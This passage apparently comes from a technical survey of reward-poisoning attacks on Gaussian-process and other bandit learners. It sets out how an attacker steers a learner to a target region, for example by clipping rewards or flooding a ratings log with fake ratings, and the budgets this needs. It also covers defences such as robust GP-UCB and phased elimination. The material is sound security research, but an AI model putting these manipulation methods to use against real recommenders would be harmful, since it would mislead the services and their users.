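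An attack can have a high success rate without harming the learner. Branin2D has three equally good maxima and Camelback2D has two, and in each function one of them lies in the target region. The attacker only has to make the learner choose that maximum over the others, and the learner loses nothing by settling there. On these functions, the tests measure the attacker's control over the learner but are a poor measure of regret.

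The success rate also depends on the size of the target region. In Hartmann6D, the region is a cube with side 0.8 inside the unit cube, so it fills about 26 percent of the domain. A learner that picked inputs at random would therefore have a success rate of about 26 percent. The target region fills about 17 percent of the domain in the three-dimensional robot task and about 9 percent in the four-dimensional task.

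### How much tampering the attacks needed

On most functions, at least one attack, at some setting, steered GP-UCB successfully at a normalized cost of about 1 or less. Over 100 queries, this means the attacker altered each reading by an average of about one percent of the objective's range or less. Levy-Hard1D required a higher normalized cost. It has several local maxima, and Han and Scarlett chose its domain and target region so that the second-best peak also lies outside the region. The attacker therefore has to suppress at least two better peaks.

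The attacks might well require more tampering in a noisier application, since the synthetic functions had very little noise. A learner that receives nearly exact readings can dismiss a falsely lowered peak after a few queries. Weekly film ratings vary more, so the service might return to good settings more often, and the attacker would have to lower the rating each time.

More tampering did not always lead to more success. On Synthetic1D, clipping failed with Δ = 0, worked most efficiently with Δ = 17.8, and tampered more than necessary with Δ = 42.5. On some other functions, stronger settings raised both the success rate and the amount of tampering, so the trade-off between them stayed about the same.

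Han and Scarlett call a setting "most efficient" if it has the highest ratio of success rate to normalized cost. This ratio can be higher for weaker attacks. An attack that draws 30 of 100 queries into the region at a normalized cost of 0.1 scores 3, while one that draws 90 at a cost of 0.5 scores 1.8. An attacker who wants control would probably prefer the second. The scatter plots of all settings are therefore more informative than the comparison of the most efficient ones.

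The most efficient settings also look better than they would in a real attack, because Han and Scarlett selected each one from 30 candidates after seeing the results and reported its performance on the same searches. A real attacker gets one attempt, and an attacker who uses aggressive subtraction because f is unknown cannot test the attack in simulation first.

### Which attack did best

Clipping performed consistently well in one and two dimensions and on the robot tasks. Aggressive subtraction also worked on most functions but usually needed more tampering. Smooth bumps and blocks mostly fell between the two. The smooth bumps did slightly better than the blocks in most experiments, and their success depended less on the chosen height. Han and Scarlett attribute the advantage to smoothness, which seems plausible because GP-UCB fits a smooth function and might make extra queries near a sharp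 edge.

The attack with a guarantee did slightly worse than the one without. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which gives conditions under which an attack must succeed but does not rank attacks by how much they change the rewards. The smooth bump in the example also lowers the sides of the hill more than necessary.

On Camelback2D, bumps and blocks had trouble reaching a high success rate. The surface is symmetric and has several global and local maxima, so it is hard to cover all the rival peaks by hand. Clipping and aggressive subtraction handle every rival peak automatically, including those the attacker might overlook. They reached higher success rates, but with more tampering.

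On Bohachevsky2D, where the target region lies on the slope of a single hill centred at the origin, the usual order reversed, and aggressive subtraction had the highest success rate and the lowest cost when each attack used its most efficient setting. Han and Scarlett think clipping did worse here because it creates a large flat top, which GP-UCB spent too long exploring.

The geometry supports this explanation only in part. On its usual domain, from −100 to 100 in both coordinates, the function falls away from the origin roughly like x_1² + 2x_2². The target region of Bohachevsky2D runs from 10 to 100 in both coordinates. The flat top would cover less than 2 percent of the domain with a margin near zero, and about 16 percent with a margin of one tenth of the function's range. So in this version the flat top is large only if the attacker chooses a large margin. In Bohachevsky-Hard2D, the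 target region runs from 50 to 100, and the flat top covers over 40 percent of the domain even with a margin near zero. Aggressive subtraction was about as efficient there as in the easier version, despite the smaller target.

### Other kernels and learners

In the main tests, GP-UCB used a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2. Before the search began, Han and Scarlett fitted the kernel's parameters to values of f at 100 points in one and two dimensions and at 1,000 points in higher dimensions. They acknowledge that this setting is idealized. A learner that already had 100 values of a one-dimensional function would have little need for another 100 queries to find its maximum.

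They therefore repeated the tests on three functions with a learner that estimates the kernel's parameters during the search, from the readings it receives. The results were broadly similar. A few searches on Synthetic1D had unusually low success rates, mainly with smooth bumps. The altered readings may have given the learner a badly wrong estimate of the kernel, making it behave unpredictably and visit the target region less often. An attacker who misleads the learner about the smoothness of f can thus lose control of where it searches. Three functions with at most two dimensions are not enough to show how common this is.

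Smoother kernels made steering easier in tests on Branin2D and Camelback2D. Elimination learners behaved much like GP-UCB on Camelback2D and the three-dimensional robot task, although Corollary 1 gives a smaller sufficient budget for them. On Forrester1D, their results had a gap that the GP-UCB results did not, possibly because elimination drops inputs abruptly instead of gradually choosing them less often. In searches this short, permanent elimination may have had little time to reduce the amount of tampering the attacker needed.

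Han and Scarlett also attacked versions of GP-UCB with wider confidence bands and a higher assumed noise level, which made the attacks more expensive.

### An attack that tunes itself

Since the best setting is hard to guess, Han and Scarlett tried an attack that adjusts its own strength during the search. Let θ_t be the strength in round t, for instance the value of h_max. The rule is

θ_t = (1 − F) · θ_(t−1) if the last K queries were all in the target region

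θ_t = (1 + F) · θ_(t−1) otherwise

with F = 0.1 and K = 3, values that they chose after a little manual tuning. If the learner stays away from the region, the attack grows stronger by 10 percent per round, so a starting value that is ten times too small reaches the right level after about 25 rounds. Once the learner settles in the region, the strength falls by half about every seven rounds.

Han and Scarlett applied the rule to aggressive subtraction on Synthetic1D, Forrester1D and Levy1D. It clearly improved the trade-off between success and cost for starting values of h_max that performed poorly when kept fixed. This makes the black-box attack more practical, because the attacker doesn't need to know f or start with a good guess of h_max. They present the rule as a proof of concept, and tests on three one-dimensional functions do not show that the same F and K would work elsewhere.

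The rule has a weakness that short tests might not reveal. Suppose the attacker in the two-hill example starts with h_max = 0.5 and the learner makes 12 queries in a row inside the region. The first two raise h_max and the next ten lower it, to about 0.21. If the learner then tries x = 0.8, the reading averages about 0.79, well above the target peak of 0.6, so the learner has good reason to return. h_max needs about seven more rounds to climb back above 0.4, the level at which the target peak looks better again. By then the learner may have several readings that look untampered and favor the true optimum.

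Theorem 1 does not apply to this attack because the false objective changes from round to round. The changes also make the attack easier to detect, because the average reward of an input outside the target region drifts as h_max rises and falls.

### Later experiments

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison, and later experiments mostly use other attacks. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) tests learners that assume only a limit on how steeply the objective can change, and states that nobody had studied attacks designed for this setting. It adapts two attacks from simpler bandits. One replaces the expected rewards outside a target region with Gaussian noise and, like aggressive subtraction, requires no knowledge of f. The other, with probability one half, pushes the rewards of good inputs below that of the worst input by a margin of 0.1.

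In a test by Ezzerg and colleagues on the Forrester function, the attacker sets readings within 0.2 of the optimum to a fixed low value and readings more than 0.5 away to a fixed high value. The attacker starts with the earliest eligible queries and stops after on the order of T^(1/3) alterations in T rounds, or about five in 100 rounds if the constant is one. GP-UCB had the highest regret of the learners tested. The attack drives the learner away from the optimum with no target region, so the test does not help rank clipping against subtraction.

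In 2022, Bogunovic and colleagues tested their phased elimination algorithm against both clipping and aggressive subtraction. Scarlett is also an author of this paper, so it is not an independent replication, but its design differs from that of the earlier tests. Each search lasted 50,000 rounds, the attacker had a fixed budget of 50 or 100, and they measured regret instead of the share of queries in the target region. On the 100-point grid, aggressive subtraction made GP-UCB's regret grow linearly, as clipping did. Steering can therefore last far longer than the 100 or 250 steps of the earlier tests, at least on this function.

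On the three-dimensional robot task, neither attack produced linear regret, although clipping had worked well on this task in Han and Scarlett's tests. The only attacks that succeeded lowered the rewards of the best three or five remaining inputs to −1. The results for clipping may differ because the two sets of tests measured success differently. A learner that settles in the target region adds little regret if the best input there is nearly as good as the optimum.

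The fixed budget may also have been too small for aggressive subtraction. With h_max = 3, a budget of 100 covers only 33 queries outside the target region. About half of the domain's 100 randomly chosen inputs lay outside the region, so the attacker could have run out of budget before the learner had tried each of those outside inputs once. On the grid, h_max was 1 and only 45 points lay outside the region, so even the smaller budget of 50 was enough to lower one reading at each of them.

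## How small the budget can be, and when steering is impossible

Theorem 1 gives a budget that always suffices when its conditions hold, and in the tests much smaller budgets sufficed on particular functions. Neither result establishes the minimum budget an attacker needs, and Han and Scarlett prove no lower bound on it. Theorists know more about simpler bandits. If the learner chooses from a finite list of unrelated arms, an attacker who can subtract any amount from the rewards always succeeds, and the only question is how large a budget this takes. If a linear model relates the arms' rewards, the attacker cannot steer the learner to some targets with any budget that grows more slowly than the horizon.

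### A logarithmic budget for unrelated arms

Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker who does not know the mean rewards can steer two standard learners to a chosen arm with total tampering of order ln T. One of them, UCB, pulls the arm with the highest value of its average reward plus 3σ√(ln t / N), where N is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. Whenever UCB pulls a rival, the attacker subtracts just enough to bring the rival's average down to

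(average reward of the target) − 2β(n) − Δ_0

Here n is the number of times the target has been pulled, β(n) is the confidence half-width that also appears in the detection test for finite arms, and Δ_0 is a margin the attacker chooses. The term 2β(n) accounts for the attacker's uncertainty about the target's mean.

After this, the rival's average trails the target's by at least Δ_0. UCB can pull the rival again only while the bonus 3σ√(ln t / N) covers this gap, so the rival's pull count N can't grow much beyond 9σ² ln t / Δ_0². With Δ_0 = σ, Jun and colleagues' bound is 2 + 9 ln T pulls per rival, or about 85 in 10,000 rounds. On average, the attacker must reduce the reward from each of these pulls by roughly the rival's true lead plus Δ_0, with a further allowance for noise.

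The other learner, ε-greedy, picks a random arm with probability ε_t and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average reward. The attacker cannot influence the random rounds. In a simulation with two arms and ε_t = 1/t, the learner pulled the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without an attack. The initial pull of the rival and the random choices would account for about five of the six rounds the attacker lost.

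### A few large reductions

An attacker can do better against UCB by making larger reductions and making them less often. Suppose a rival's true mean exceeds the target's by a gap g, and the learner has pulled the rival N times. To keep UCB on the target until round T, the attacker must have lowered the rival's average by about g + 3σ√(ln T / N). The total is N times this amount:

N · g + 3σ√(N ln T)

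This total is smallest at N = 1. With g = 0.4, σ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, it rises quickly with N:

| Pulls of the rival | Average reduction per pull | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49 |

An attacker who knows T can therefore falsify each rival's first reading heavily and stop there. Jun and colleagues also needed to know T to achieve their √(ln T) budget, and they asked whether an attacker without this knowledge could match it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives an attack that matches it up to factors of ln ln T without knowing T. After the n-th pull of a rival, the attacker pushes its average below the target's by at least 3σ · 1.1^n. This gap grows by 10 percent with every pull and soon exceeds any bonus UCB can add. By Zuo's bound, the learner pulls each rival at most 12 times in 10,000 rounds and at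 most 15 times in ten million.

Zuo also proved a matching lower bound for two arms, the better of which leads by g. With high probability, the attacker needs a budget at least on the order of g + σ√(ln T) to hold the better arm below a fixed small share of the rounds. The proof is based on the last round in which UCB pulls the target. In that round the better arm must have the lower index, even though the learner has already pulled it N ≥ 1 times. By then the attacker must have used a budget of about N · g plus a constant times σ√(N ln T), and this amount is smallest at N = 1.

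Against ε-greedy with ε_t proportional to 1/t, Zuo's lower bound is of order g · ln T, which grows faster. The learner's random rounds sample the better arm about ln T times in total, and the attacker has to offset that arm's lead each time. Zuo suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomized learners for this reason. GP-UCB is also deterministic, so it lacks this protection.

Nobody seems to have tried Zuo's method on a continuous domain. A very low reading at one input would lower the predictions at neighbouring inputs, which would help the attacker near a rival peak but hurt it near the target region. The reductions also grow without bound as T increases, so they conflict with the learner's norm limit, as an ever-growing clipping margin does.

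### When the attacker does not know the learner

These budgets are small partly because the attacker exploits the rule the learner follows. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, considered an attacker who knows only that the learner's regret is at most of order T^α, for some α between ½ and 1. Their learners face losses between 0 and 1 that need not follow any probability distribution.

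The attack is simple if the target's loss never exceeds 1 − ρ for some fixed ρ > 0. The attacker leaves the target's loss unchanged and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. Each pull of another arm adds at least ρ to the learner's regret, so the number of such pulls and the total tampering are both at most of order T^α/ρ. The crude value of N_0 in Theorem 1 also comes from dividing a regret bound by the margin.

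Ma and Zhou proved that no attacker with so little knowledge can improve on the power T^α. Their proof uses Exp3, a learner that assigns each arm a probability and lowers it as losses from that arm accumulate. A learning rate η controls how strongly it reacts. With m arms and equal starting probabilities, Exp3 pulls a given arm on average at least

T/m − ηT · L

times, where L is the expected total loss that it receives from that arm. Suppose a rival's true loss is always zero, so that all of L comes from the attacker. To make the rival's share of the rounds vanish, the attacker must raise L to about 1/(ηm). If η is of order T^(−α), this is of order T^α for a fixed number of arms. Exp3 with this learning rate still has regret of order T^α, so an attacker who must succeed against every learner with that guarantee has to be ready for one that reacts this slowly.

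The difference from UCB is large in practice. In a two-armed test where the target's loss was 0.5 and the rival's was 0, the attacker needed total tampering of about 14,500 over a million rounds to make Exp3 pull the target 98.5 percent of the time. The lower bound covers finite lists of arms, but it suggests that an attacker who knows only a GP learner's regret rate may also need a budget as large as that rate in the worst case.

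### Separate models for each arm

Real recommenders often use information about the user. A linear contextual bandit represents the user who arrives in each round by a vector x. Each arm a has its own unknown parameter θ_a, and its expected reward is xᵀθ_a. Garcelon and colleagues showed that in this setting an attacker can steer any learner with sublinear regret to a chosen set of arms, with total tampering that grows more slowly than T.

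If expected rewards are assumed to lie above 0 and at most 1, replacing all non-target rewards with noise around zero makes a target arm look best for every user. The attacker does not need to estimate any θ_a. For LinUCB, the linear version of UCB, the explicit bound on the number of non-target pulls grows like (ln T)².

If rewards have no lower limit, reducing them to zero may not be enough, and the attacker has to adapt the reductions to the readings so far. The rewards from an arm then no longer follow one fixed distribution, so the learner's regret guarantee may not hold, and the general argument breaks down. Garcelon and colleagues still prove, using the details of LinUCB, that such an attack works against it with a total change to the rewards of order ln T.

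The attack works because each arm has its own parameter, so a false reading for one film changes the learner's estimate of only that film.

### A target that no linear model can favour

Steering can become impossible when all arms share one parameter, as in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* by Wang and colleagues. Suppose the target arm has the vector x̃ and a true reward r > 0, and another arm has the vector 2x̃. Under any parameter θ̃, the second arm earns twice as much as the target. A linear false objective that leaves the target's reward at r must therefore give the second arm 2r, so it cannot make the target the best arm.

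The attacker could drop the linear model and report zero whenever the learner pulls the rival. This would work against a learner that treats the arms as unrelated, but LinUCB fits one parameter to all readings. Let x̃ be the number 1 and the rival the number 2. LinUCB estimates

θ̂ = (sum of input × reading) / (λ + sum of squared inputs)

With λ = 1 and r = 0.5, θ̂ is about 500/1,041 = 0.48 after 1,000 true readings of the target and ten readings of the rival that the attacker has set to zero. LinUCB still predicts 0.96 for the rival, compared with 0.48 for the target.

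LinUCB's uncertainty is also twice as large at the rival, so the learner prefers the target only if θ̂ is negative. Each true reading of the target adds r to the numerator of θ̂. Each unit of tampering removes at most 2 from it, and removes that much only when applied to the rival. Ignoring noise, the attacker therefore needs at least r/2 units of tampering for every pull of the target. Keeping LinUCB on the target for 10,000 rounds would take at least 2,500 units, and this grows in proportion to the horizon.

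### The test for attackability

Wang and colleagues' search for a false parameter θ̃ decides all such cases. It is a convex program, and one way to read it is to split each rival's vector into a multiple of the target's vector and a remainder perpendicular to it:

x_a = s_a · x̃ + u_a

The untampered readings of the target fix the part of the parameter that lies along x̃, called θ_∥. The attacker can choose only the perpendicular part θ_⊥, within the norm limit. The target's lead over rival a is then

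(1 − s_a) · r − u_aᵀθ_⊥

The program maximizes the smallest of these leads. Standard software can find the maximum, ε*, because the norm limit is convex and the other constraints are linear. For the doubled arm, s_a = 2 and u_a = 0, so ε* can't exceed −r.

The test also has a geometric version if we ignore the norm limit. For a target with positive reward, the attack is impossible exactly when some weighted average of the rivals' vectors equals the target's vector multiplied by a number that is at least one. In the earlier three-arm example, the attack is impossible because the rivals (1, 2) and (−1, 2) average to (0, 2), which is twice the target (0, 1), even though neither rival is itself a multiple of the target.

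When ε* is not positive, the attack fails against LinUCB but may still work against other learners. The doubled arm protects LinUCB but not a learner that doesn't use the vectors. A linear model that fits the true rewards is therefore also a defence, although people probably chose it to speed up learning.

A positive ε* can also be very small. Suppose the third arm in the example is (−0.9, 0) instead of (−1, 2). The false parameter must then have the form (α, 1), with α between about −1.11 and −1, and the best possible lead is about 0.05. The target's true reward is 1, so the learner must detect a difference of about 5 percent of that reward before it settles. Wang and colleagues use a similar case to argue that an attacker who does not know the true parameter could hardly guess a suitable false one at the start.

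The proposed attack for this situation has two stages. In the first, which lasts about √T rounds against LinUCB, the attacker falsifies the rewards of all arms so that the target looks best. The learner then pulls the target often, and the attacker privately records its true rewards. In the second stage, the attacker solves the program using the target's estimated reward. If ε* is positive, the attacker corrects for the false target rewards from the first stage and then alters only the rivals' rewards. A longer first stage gives a better estimate but uses more budget. The best balance gives total tampering of order T^(3/4), or T^(4/5) against a learner designed to tolerate corruption.

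An attacker who knows the true parameter needs a budget of at most about √T/ε*, because LinUCB's regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues' theorem shows which targets are possible but does not give the smallest budget for reaching one, and they leave lower bounds on the budget to future work.

### Sequences of decisions

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear Markov decision processes, in which a known feature vector describes each pair of a state (a situation) and an action. Rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in this vector. The attacker's target policy specifies one action for each state.

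This version of the program compares actions by their total reward over the rest of the episode, instead of their immediate reward, in every state that the target policy can reach. With a single step per episode, the conditions reduce to those for linear bandits. With several steps, an attacker who cannot make a rival action look bad through its immediate reward may be able to lower the rewards that follow it.

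The program also allows several acceptable actions per state, which makes the target more like a region than a point. This works only if all the acceptable policies visit the same states. Otherwise the false rewards might lead the learner to a policy that visits states where no attack is workable.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car that must climb a hill, and a pendulum. None of these is linear, so they trained a neural network to find features that make each task approximately linear. They attacked 100 versions of each task that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. Depending on the task, the learner adopted the target behaviour in 97 to 100 percent of the vulnerable versions, and the attack failed in 88 to 93 percent of the robust ones.

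Training the network repeatedly on the same task produced both vulnerable and robust versions. Whether the task is classed as vulnerable or robust therefore depends as much on how the learner represents it as on the task itself, and the paper offers no guarantee for the original nonlinear task. A kernel is also a choice of representation, so two GP learners with different kernels could well differ in how easily an attacker can steer them, even on the same objective.

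### Bounded rewards and prior data

Clipping and Zuo's attack both assume that the attacker can push a rival as low as necessary, but on a one-to-five-star scale, no fake rating can be lower than one. If the target's own average is barely above one star, pushing down the rivals hardly helps.

*Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026) works out the smallest attack for this case, measured by the number of fake ratings rather than the summed size of the changes. A UCB learner starts with a log of past ratings, and the attacker can add fake ratings to it only before the search begins. All fake ratings must lie within the permitted range.

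Let R be the width of the range, and suppose the attacker wants the target's average to stay at least ρ above the lowest possible rating until round T. If the target is truly worth the minimum, this takes about Tρ/R top ratings, because genuine ratings from nearly T rounds will dilute them. Each of the m − 1 rivals needs about 9σ² ln T / ρ² of the lowest ratings, enough to shrink its UCB bonus to ρ. The total is

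Tρ/R + 9σ²(m − 1) ln T / ρ²

Raising ρ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. At the best ρ, the first term is twice the second, so two thirds of the fake ratings promote the target. The total is of order T^(2/3) · (m ln T)^(1/3). The paper proves that, for a target this close to the minimum, every attack that makes UCB choose the target in all later rounds needs at least this many fake ratings, to leading order. Any attack that uses only this many must also split them about 2:1.

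With ten arms, a million rounds, σ = 0.5 and ratings of 0 or 1, the formula gives about 124,000 fake ratings, 82,000 of them for the target. One of the paper's tests on film ratings used these settings. Its target was a film that only 11 of 669 viewers had rated highly, and UCB chose it in every round after the attack. By the same formula, an attacker who relied on the film's true average and only suppressed its rivals would need over a million fake ratings, more than the number of rounds.

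If the target is well above the minimum, suppression again requires the least tampering, and the amount needed falls to order m ln T. For a film that half of the viewers like, the same formula gives about 1,100 fake ratings. So the older advice to lower the rivals instead of raising the target still holds for most targets. The paper assumes that the original log is small and that the learner uses every entry as given. A long genuine history would make the averages harder to shift.

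Ma and Zhou found a similar change when the target's loss can reach the maximum of 1. The attacker then has to lower the target's loss as well, by an amount that shrinks over the rounds, and the total tampering rises from order T^α to order T^((1+α)/2). In a test where the target had the maximum loss in every round, the attacker used about 114,000 units of tampering over a million rounds, nearly eight times as much as in the easier test. Whether a better attack could reach the lower bound of T^α is an open problem.

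### What carries over to kernels

A GP learner also uses a linear model, but with as many dimensions as the kernel requires. Each input corresponds to a vector, and the inner product of two vectors is the kernel value k(x, x'). If k(x, x) = 1 everywhere, every vector has length one, so no input's vector can be twice another's, and an average of several different vectors is always shorter than the target's. The geometric obstacle in Wang and colleagues' examples therefore never arises on a finite set of inputs, and the norm limit is the only obstacle left.

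Their way of splitting the vectors shows how this limit works. Let v be the true value of the target peak, which the attacker leaves unchanged, and let k be the kernel value between the peak and some outside input. With a norm of at most B, the false objective can place the outside input below the peak by at most

(1 − k) · v + √((1 − k²)(B² − v²))

The factor 1 − k² is the squared length of the part of the outside input perpendicular to the target, and B² − v² is the squared norm left over after accounting for the target's value. With v = 0.6 and B = 1, an outside input can look at most 0.41 worse than the target when k = 0.9, and at most 0.12 worse when k = 0.99. Under the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, these inputs lie about 0.37 and 0.11 length-scales from the target. A smooth kernel only restricts an outside input's value, and does so less tightly as distance from the target grows, whereas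 in a linear bandit the input's vector can determine its value completely.

This gives a necessary condition on f̃ for each outside input separately. An attack outside the limit might still succeed, because GP-UCB uses B to set the width of its confidence band and does not force its predictions to have a norm of at most B. No necessary and sufficient condition appears to exist for Gaussian process bandits with these kernels.

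The problem is particularly hard to settle for the squared exponential kernel, because the true values inside the target region determine the whole function, much as the target's reward determines that of the doubled arm. Every attack whose budget grows more slowly than T might therefore eventually fail against a GP-UCB learner with this kernel. Yet this learner was the easiest to steer in tests of 100 queries, and no result indicates how long a search would have to last before such attacks failed.

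## Defences for a learner that knows the budget

While the attacker's budget C lasts, no learner can tell a clipped objective from a true one, so a defence has to outlast the budget. A learner that knows C, or an upper limit on it, can calculate how far false readings could have moved its predictions. It can then keep an input as a candidate until tampering could no longer explain that input's poor readings. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that, for a related class of bandits, a learner that overestimates C keeps its guarantee, though its regret bound may grow.

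Two defences for Gaussian process bandits rely on knowing the attacker's budget. Robust GP-UCB is GP-UCB with a wider confidence band. Robust phased elimination queries a few inputs many times each, so an attacker has to falsify many readings to change one average.

### Wider confidence bounds

In 2020, Bogunovic and colleagues worked out how far an attacker can move a GP's predictions. Write c for the column of corruptions so far. The prediction is linear in the readings, so the corruptions shift it at x by

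k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ c

and the size of this shift is at most (C/√λ) · σ_t(x).

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the shift by σ_t(x)/√λ times the square root of cᵀK_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹c. Each eigenvalue of K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ has the form κ/(κ + λ), where κ is an eigenvalue of K_t, and is therefore below one. The square root is then at most the Euclidean norm of c, which is at most the sum of the absolute values of the corruptions, and this sum is at most C.

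In the earlier one-reading example, lowering the reading at x_1 by one unit moved the prediction at x by 0.64, within the formula's limit of 1.40. The prediction at x_1 itself fell by 0.80, within the limit of 0.89.

Robust GP-UCB adds this allowance to its exploration weight:

x_t maximizes μ_t(x) + (√β_t + C/√λ) · σ_t(x)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the widened band contains f at every input and in every round, however the attacker uses the budget. This prevents the learner from settling in the target region. If it stayed there, its uncertainty at the target peak would shrink and the upper edge of the band there would approach f(x̃*), while the upper edge at x* would never fall below f(x*), which is higher. The learner must therefore eventually return to the neighbourhood of x*, where every further false reading uses up more of the attacker's budget.

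Bogunovic and colleagues illustrate this on a function with a global peak and a lower local one. Whenever the learner queries a region around the global peak, the attacker lowers the reading by a third of the peak's height, until the budget of 3.5 runs out. If the peak had a height of 1, that budget would allow ten full reductions. GP-UCB stops querying the region early and spends the rest of its 50 steps around the local peak. The learner with the wider band keeps querying the region until the budget runs out, and then finds the global peak.

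Without tampering, it's natural to set λ to the true noise variance, but if that variance is small, the prediction follows false readings very closely. A larger λ makes the prediction respond less to each reading, but with a very large λ the learner hardly learns from any of them. Bogunovic and colleagues use λ = 1 in their proofs for mathematical convenience, and say that other values may work well in practice.

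### The price of the wider band

As with ordinary GP-UCB, the regret in each round is at most the full width of the band at the queried input. For λ = 1, summing the widths gives the usual regret bound plus

4C · √(γ_T T)

For two weights and ν = 5/2, this term grows like C · T^0.64. Some dependence on the budget C is unavoidable, since any learner can suffer regret of order C. But this bound multiplies C by a quantity that grows faster than √T, and in 2020 it was unclear whether a learner could avoid this multiplication.

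The larger weight makes the learner query more bad inputs even if nobody tampers. Suppose √β_t = 2, λ = 1 and C = 10, so that the weight rises from 2 to 12. The bound on queries to bad inputs grows at least with the square of the weight, so it rises at least 36-fold. These extra queries also make the learner harder to steer, because the budget in Theorem 1 is proportional to the number of bad queries.

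A service that only needs one good setting at the end can report the queried input that had the highest lower confidence bound when the learner chose it. Bogunovic and colleagues show that this input's value is within Δ of the optimum after on the order of γ_T(√β_T + C)²/Δ² rounds. If √β_T = 2, and ignoring the growth of γ_T, preparing for C = 10 takes 36 times as many rounds as preparing for C = 0.

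Much of the widening is unnecessary against an attack that spreads its budget over many readings. The last step of the proof replaces the square root of the sum of the squared alterations with C, and the two are equal only if the attacker uses its whole budget on one reading. If no single alteration exceeds s, the root is at most √(sC), and the learner can add √(sC)/√λ to its weight instead of C/√λ. Bogunovic and colleagues limit the size of each corruption in their 2020 paper, but they don't use the limit in this way.

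The film-service attacker can shift each week's average by at most 0.04 stars, so C = 4 over 100 weeks, but the allowance √(0.04 · 4) is only 0.4. In the two-hill example, the clipping attack with a margin of 0.1 uses 10 units in total and never lowers a reading by more than 0.5, so an allowance of √(0.5 · 10), or about 2.2, would be enough.

### Why repetition makes hiding expensive

Suppose an input is unrelated to all others and the learner has queried it n times. An attacker with budget C can shift the average of the n readings by at most C/n. The learner's uncertainty at that input is about √(λ/n), so robust GP-UCB allows for a shift of about C/√n, far more than necessary. With C = 10 and n = 100, it allows for a shift of 1.0, although the attacker can shift the average by at most 0.1.

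The size of the allowance affects how quickly a learner can tell the two hills apart. Their peaks differ by 0.4, so the allowance at each has to fall below 0.2. That takes 2,500 queries of each peak if the allowance is C/√n, but only 50 if it is C/n. GP-UCB can't safely use the smaller allowance in general, because it may query each input only once.

Bogunovic and colleagues designed robust phased elimination in 2022 to force this repetition. The learner works in epochs, each with a nominal length l_h that starts at 2 and doubles every time. In each epoch it takes five steps:

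1. It plans l_h queries, always choosing the most uncertain input still in play. It recomputes the uncertainties only when det(I + K/λ) has grown by a factor η since the last update, and until then it chooses the same input again.
2. It queries every planned input at least ψ · l_h times, and more often if the plan contains it more often.
3. It averages the readings at each input and computes new predictions from this epoch's readings alone.
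4. It widens the band by adding C√u_h/(l_h ψ λ) to the exploration weight, where u_h is the actual number of queries in the epoch.
5. It discards every input whose upper edge lies below the highest lower edge.

Because the learner rarely recomputes its uncertainties, each plan contains only a few different inputs. Every switch raises ½ ln det(I + K/λ) by at least ½ ln η, and this quantity can't exceed γ_T, so an epoch has at most 2γ_T/ln η different inputs. In the theory, ψ = ln η/(2γ_T), which keeps the actual length of an epoch below three times its nominal length.

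For example, let η = e, γ_T = 10 and l_h = 1,024. The epoch then has at most 20 different inputs, and the learner queries each at least 0.05 · l_h times, which is at least 52 queries. Suppose one of these inputs is the true optimum at x = 0.8 in the two-hill example. The attacker has to use 26 units of budget in this epoch to hold its average reward at 0.5, and about twice as much in the next. An attacker with 10 units can lower the average by at most 0.19, to about 0.81, which is still well above the target peak.

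Each query GP-UCB makes at x = 0.8 also uses up some of the attacker's budget, but GP-UCB stops querying there once the readings look poor. Phased elimination makes all its planned queries regardless of the readings. It bases the plan on uncertainties that do not depend on the readings, so an attacker cannot influence the plan within an epoch. The attacker can only try to get the optimum discarded at the end of the epoch, and the widened band prevents this as long as the total tampering stays within C. False readings from earlier epochs do no lasting damage, because the learner no longer uses them.

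The protection comes from the repeated queries and the tighter limit they allow on the attacker's influence. The averaging in step 3 does not change the predictions. A GP gives equal weight to all readings at the same input, so replacing each of them with their average leaves the weighted sum the same. Bogunovic and colleagues use this fact for the noise in their proof, and it also applies to the corruptions.

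### How close the guarantees come to the lower bounds

With high probability, the regret of phased elimination is at most of order

√(γ_T T) + C · γ_T^(3/2)

up to logarithmic factors. The budget no longer multiplies a power of T directly. The first term is also smaller than GP-UCB's worst case of γ_T√T, because the learner plans each epoch without looking at its readings, and this permits a narrower band. The result holds directly for finite sets of inputs, and with some extra work for continuous domains. The attacker may see each input before choosing the corruption.

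The terms that depend on C compare as follows, without constants and with only those logarithmic factors whose power depends on d:

| Kernel | Lower bound | Robust GP-UCB | Phased elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | C · d | C · √(dT) | C · d^(3/2) |
| Squared exponential | C · (ln T)^(d/2) | C · √T · (ln T)^(d/2) | C · (ln T)^(3d/2) |
| Matérn | C^(ν/(d+ν)) · T^(d/(d+ν)) | C · T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) | C · T^(3d/(4ν+2d)) |

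For a Matérn kernel with two weights and ν = 5/2, elimination lowers the exponent of T from 0.64 to 0.43. With C = 10 and T = 10,000, the term falls from about 3,700 to about 520, and the lower bound is about 215. Elimination also tolerates larger budgets. Ignoring constants, its bound exceeds T, and so becomes useless, when C passes about 190, compared with about 27 for robust GP-UCB.

Bogunovic and colleagues call their result near-optimal for the squared exponential kernel because it differs from the lower bound only in the power of ln T, but that difference is large at realistic horizons. With d = 2, C = 10 and T = 10,000, the corruption term is about 7,800 for elimination and 9,200 for robust GP-UCB, while the lower bound is 92. Elimination is clearly better than robust GP-UCB only in much longer searches.

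The constants delay that advantage further. With η = e and λ = 1, the explicit bound for elimination contains the term 237 · log₂T · C · γ_T^(3/2), while the corresponding term for robust GP-UCB is 4C√(γ_T T). If γ_T stayed at 10, elimination's term would become smaller only after about 280 million rounds.

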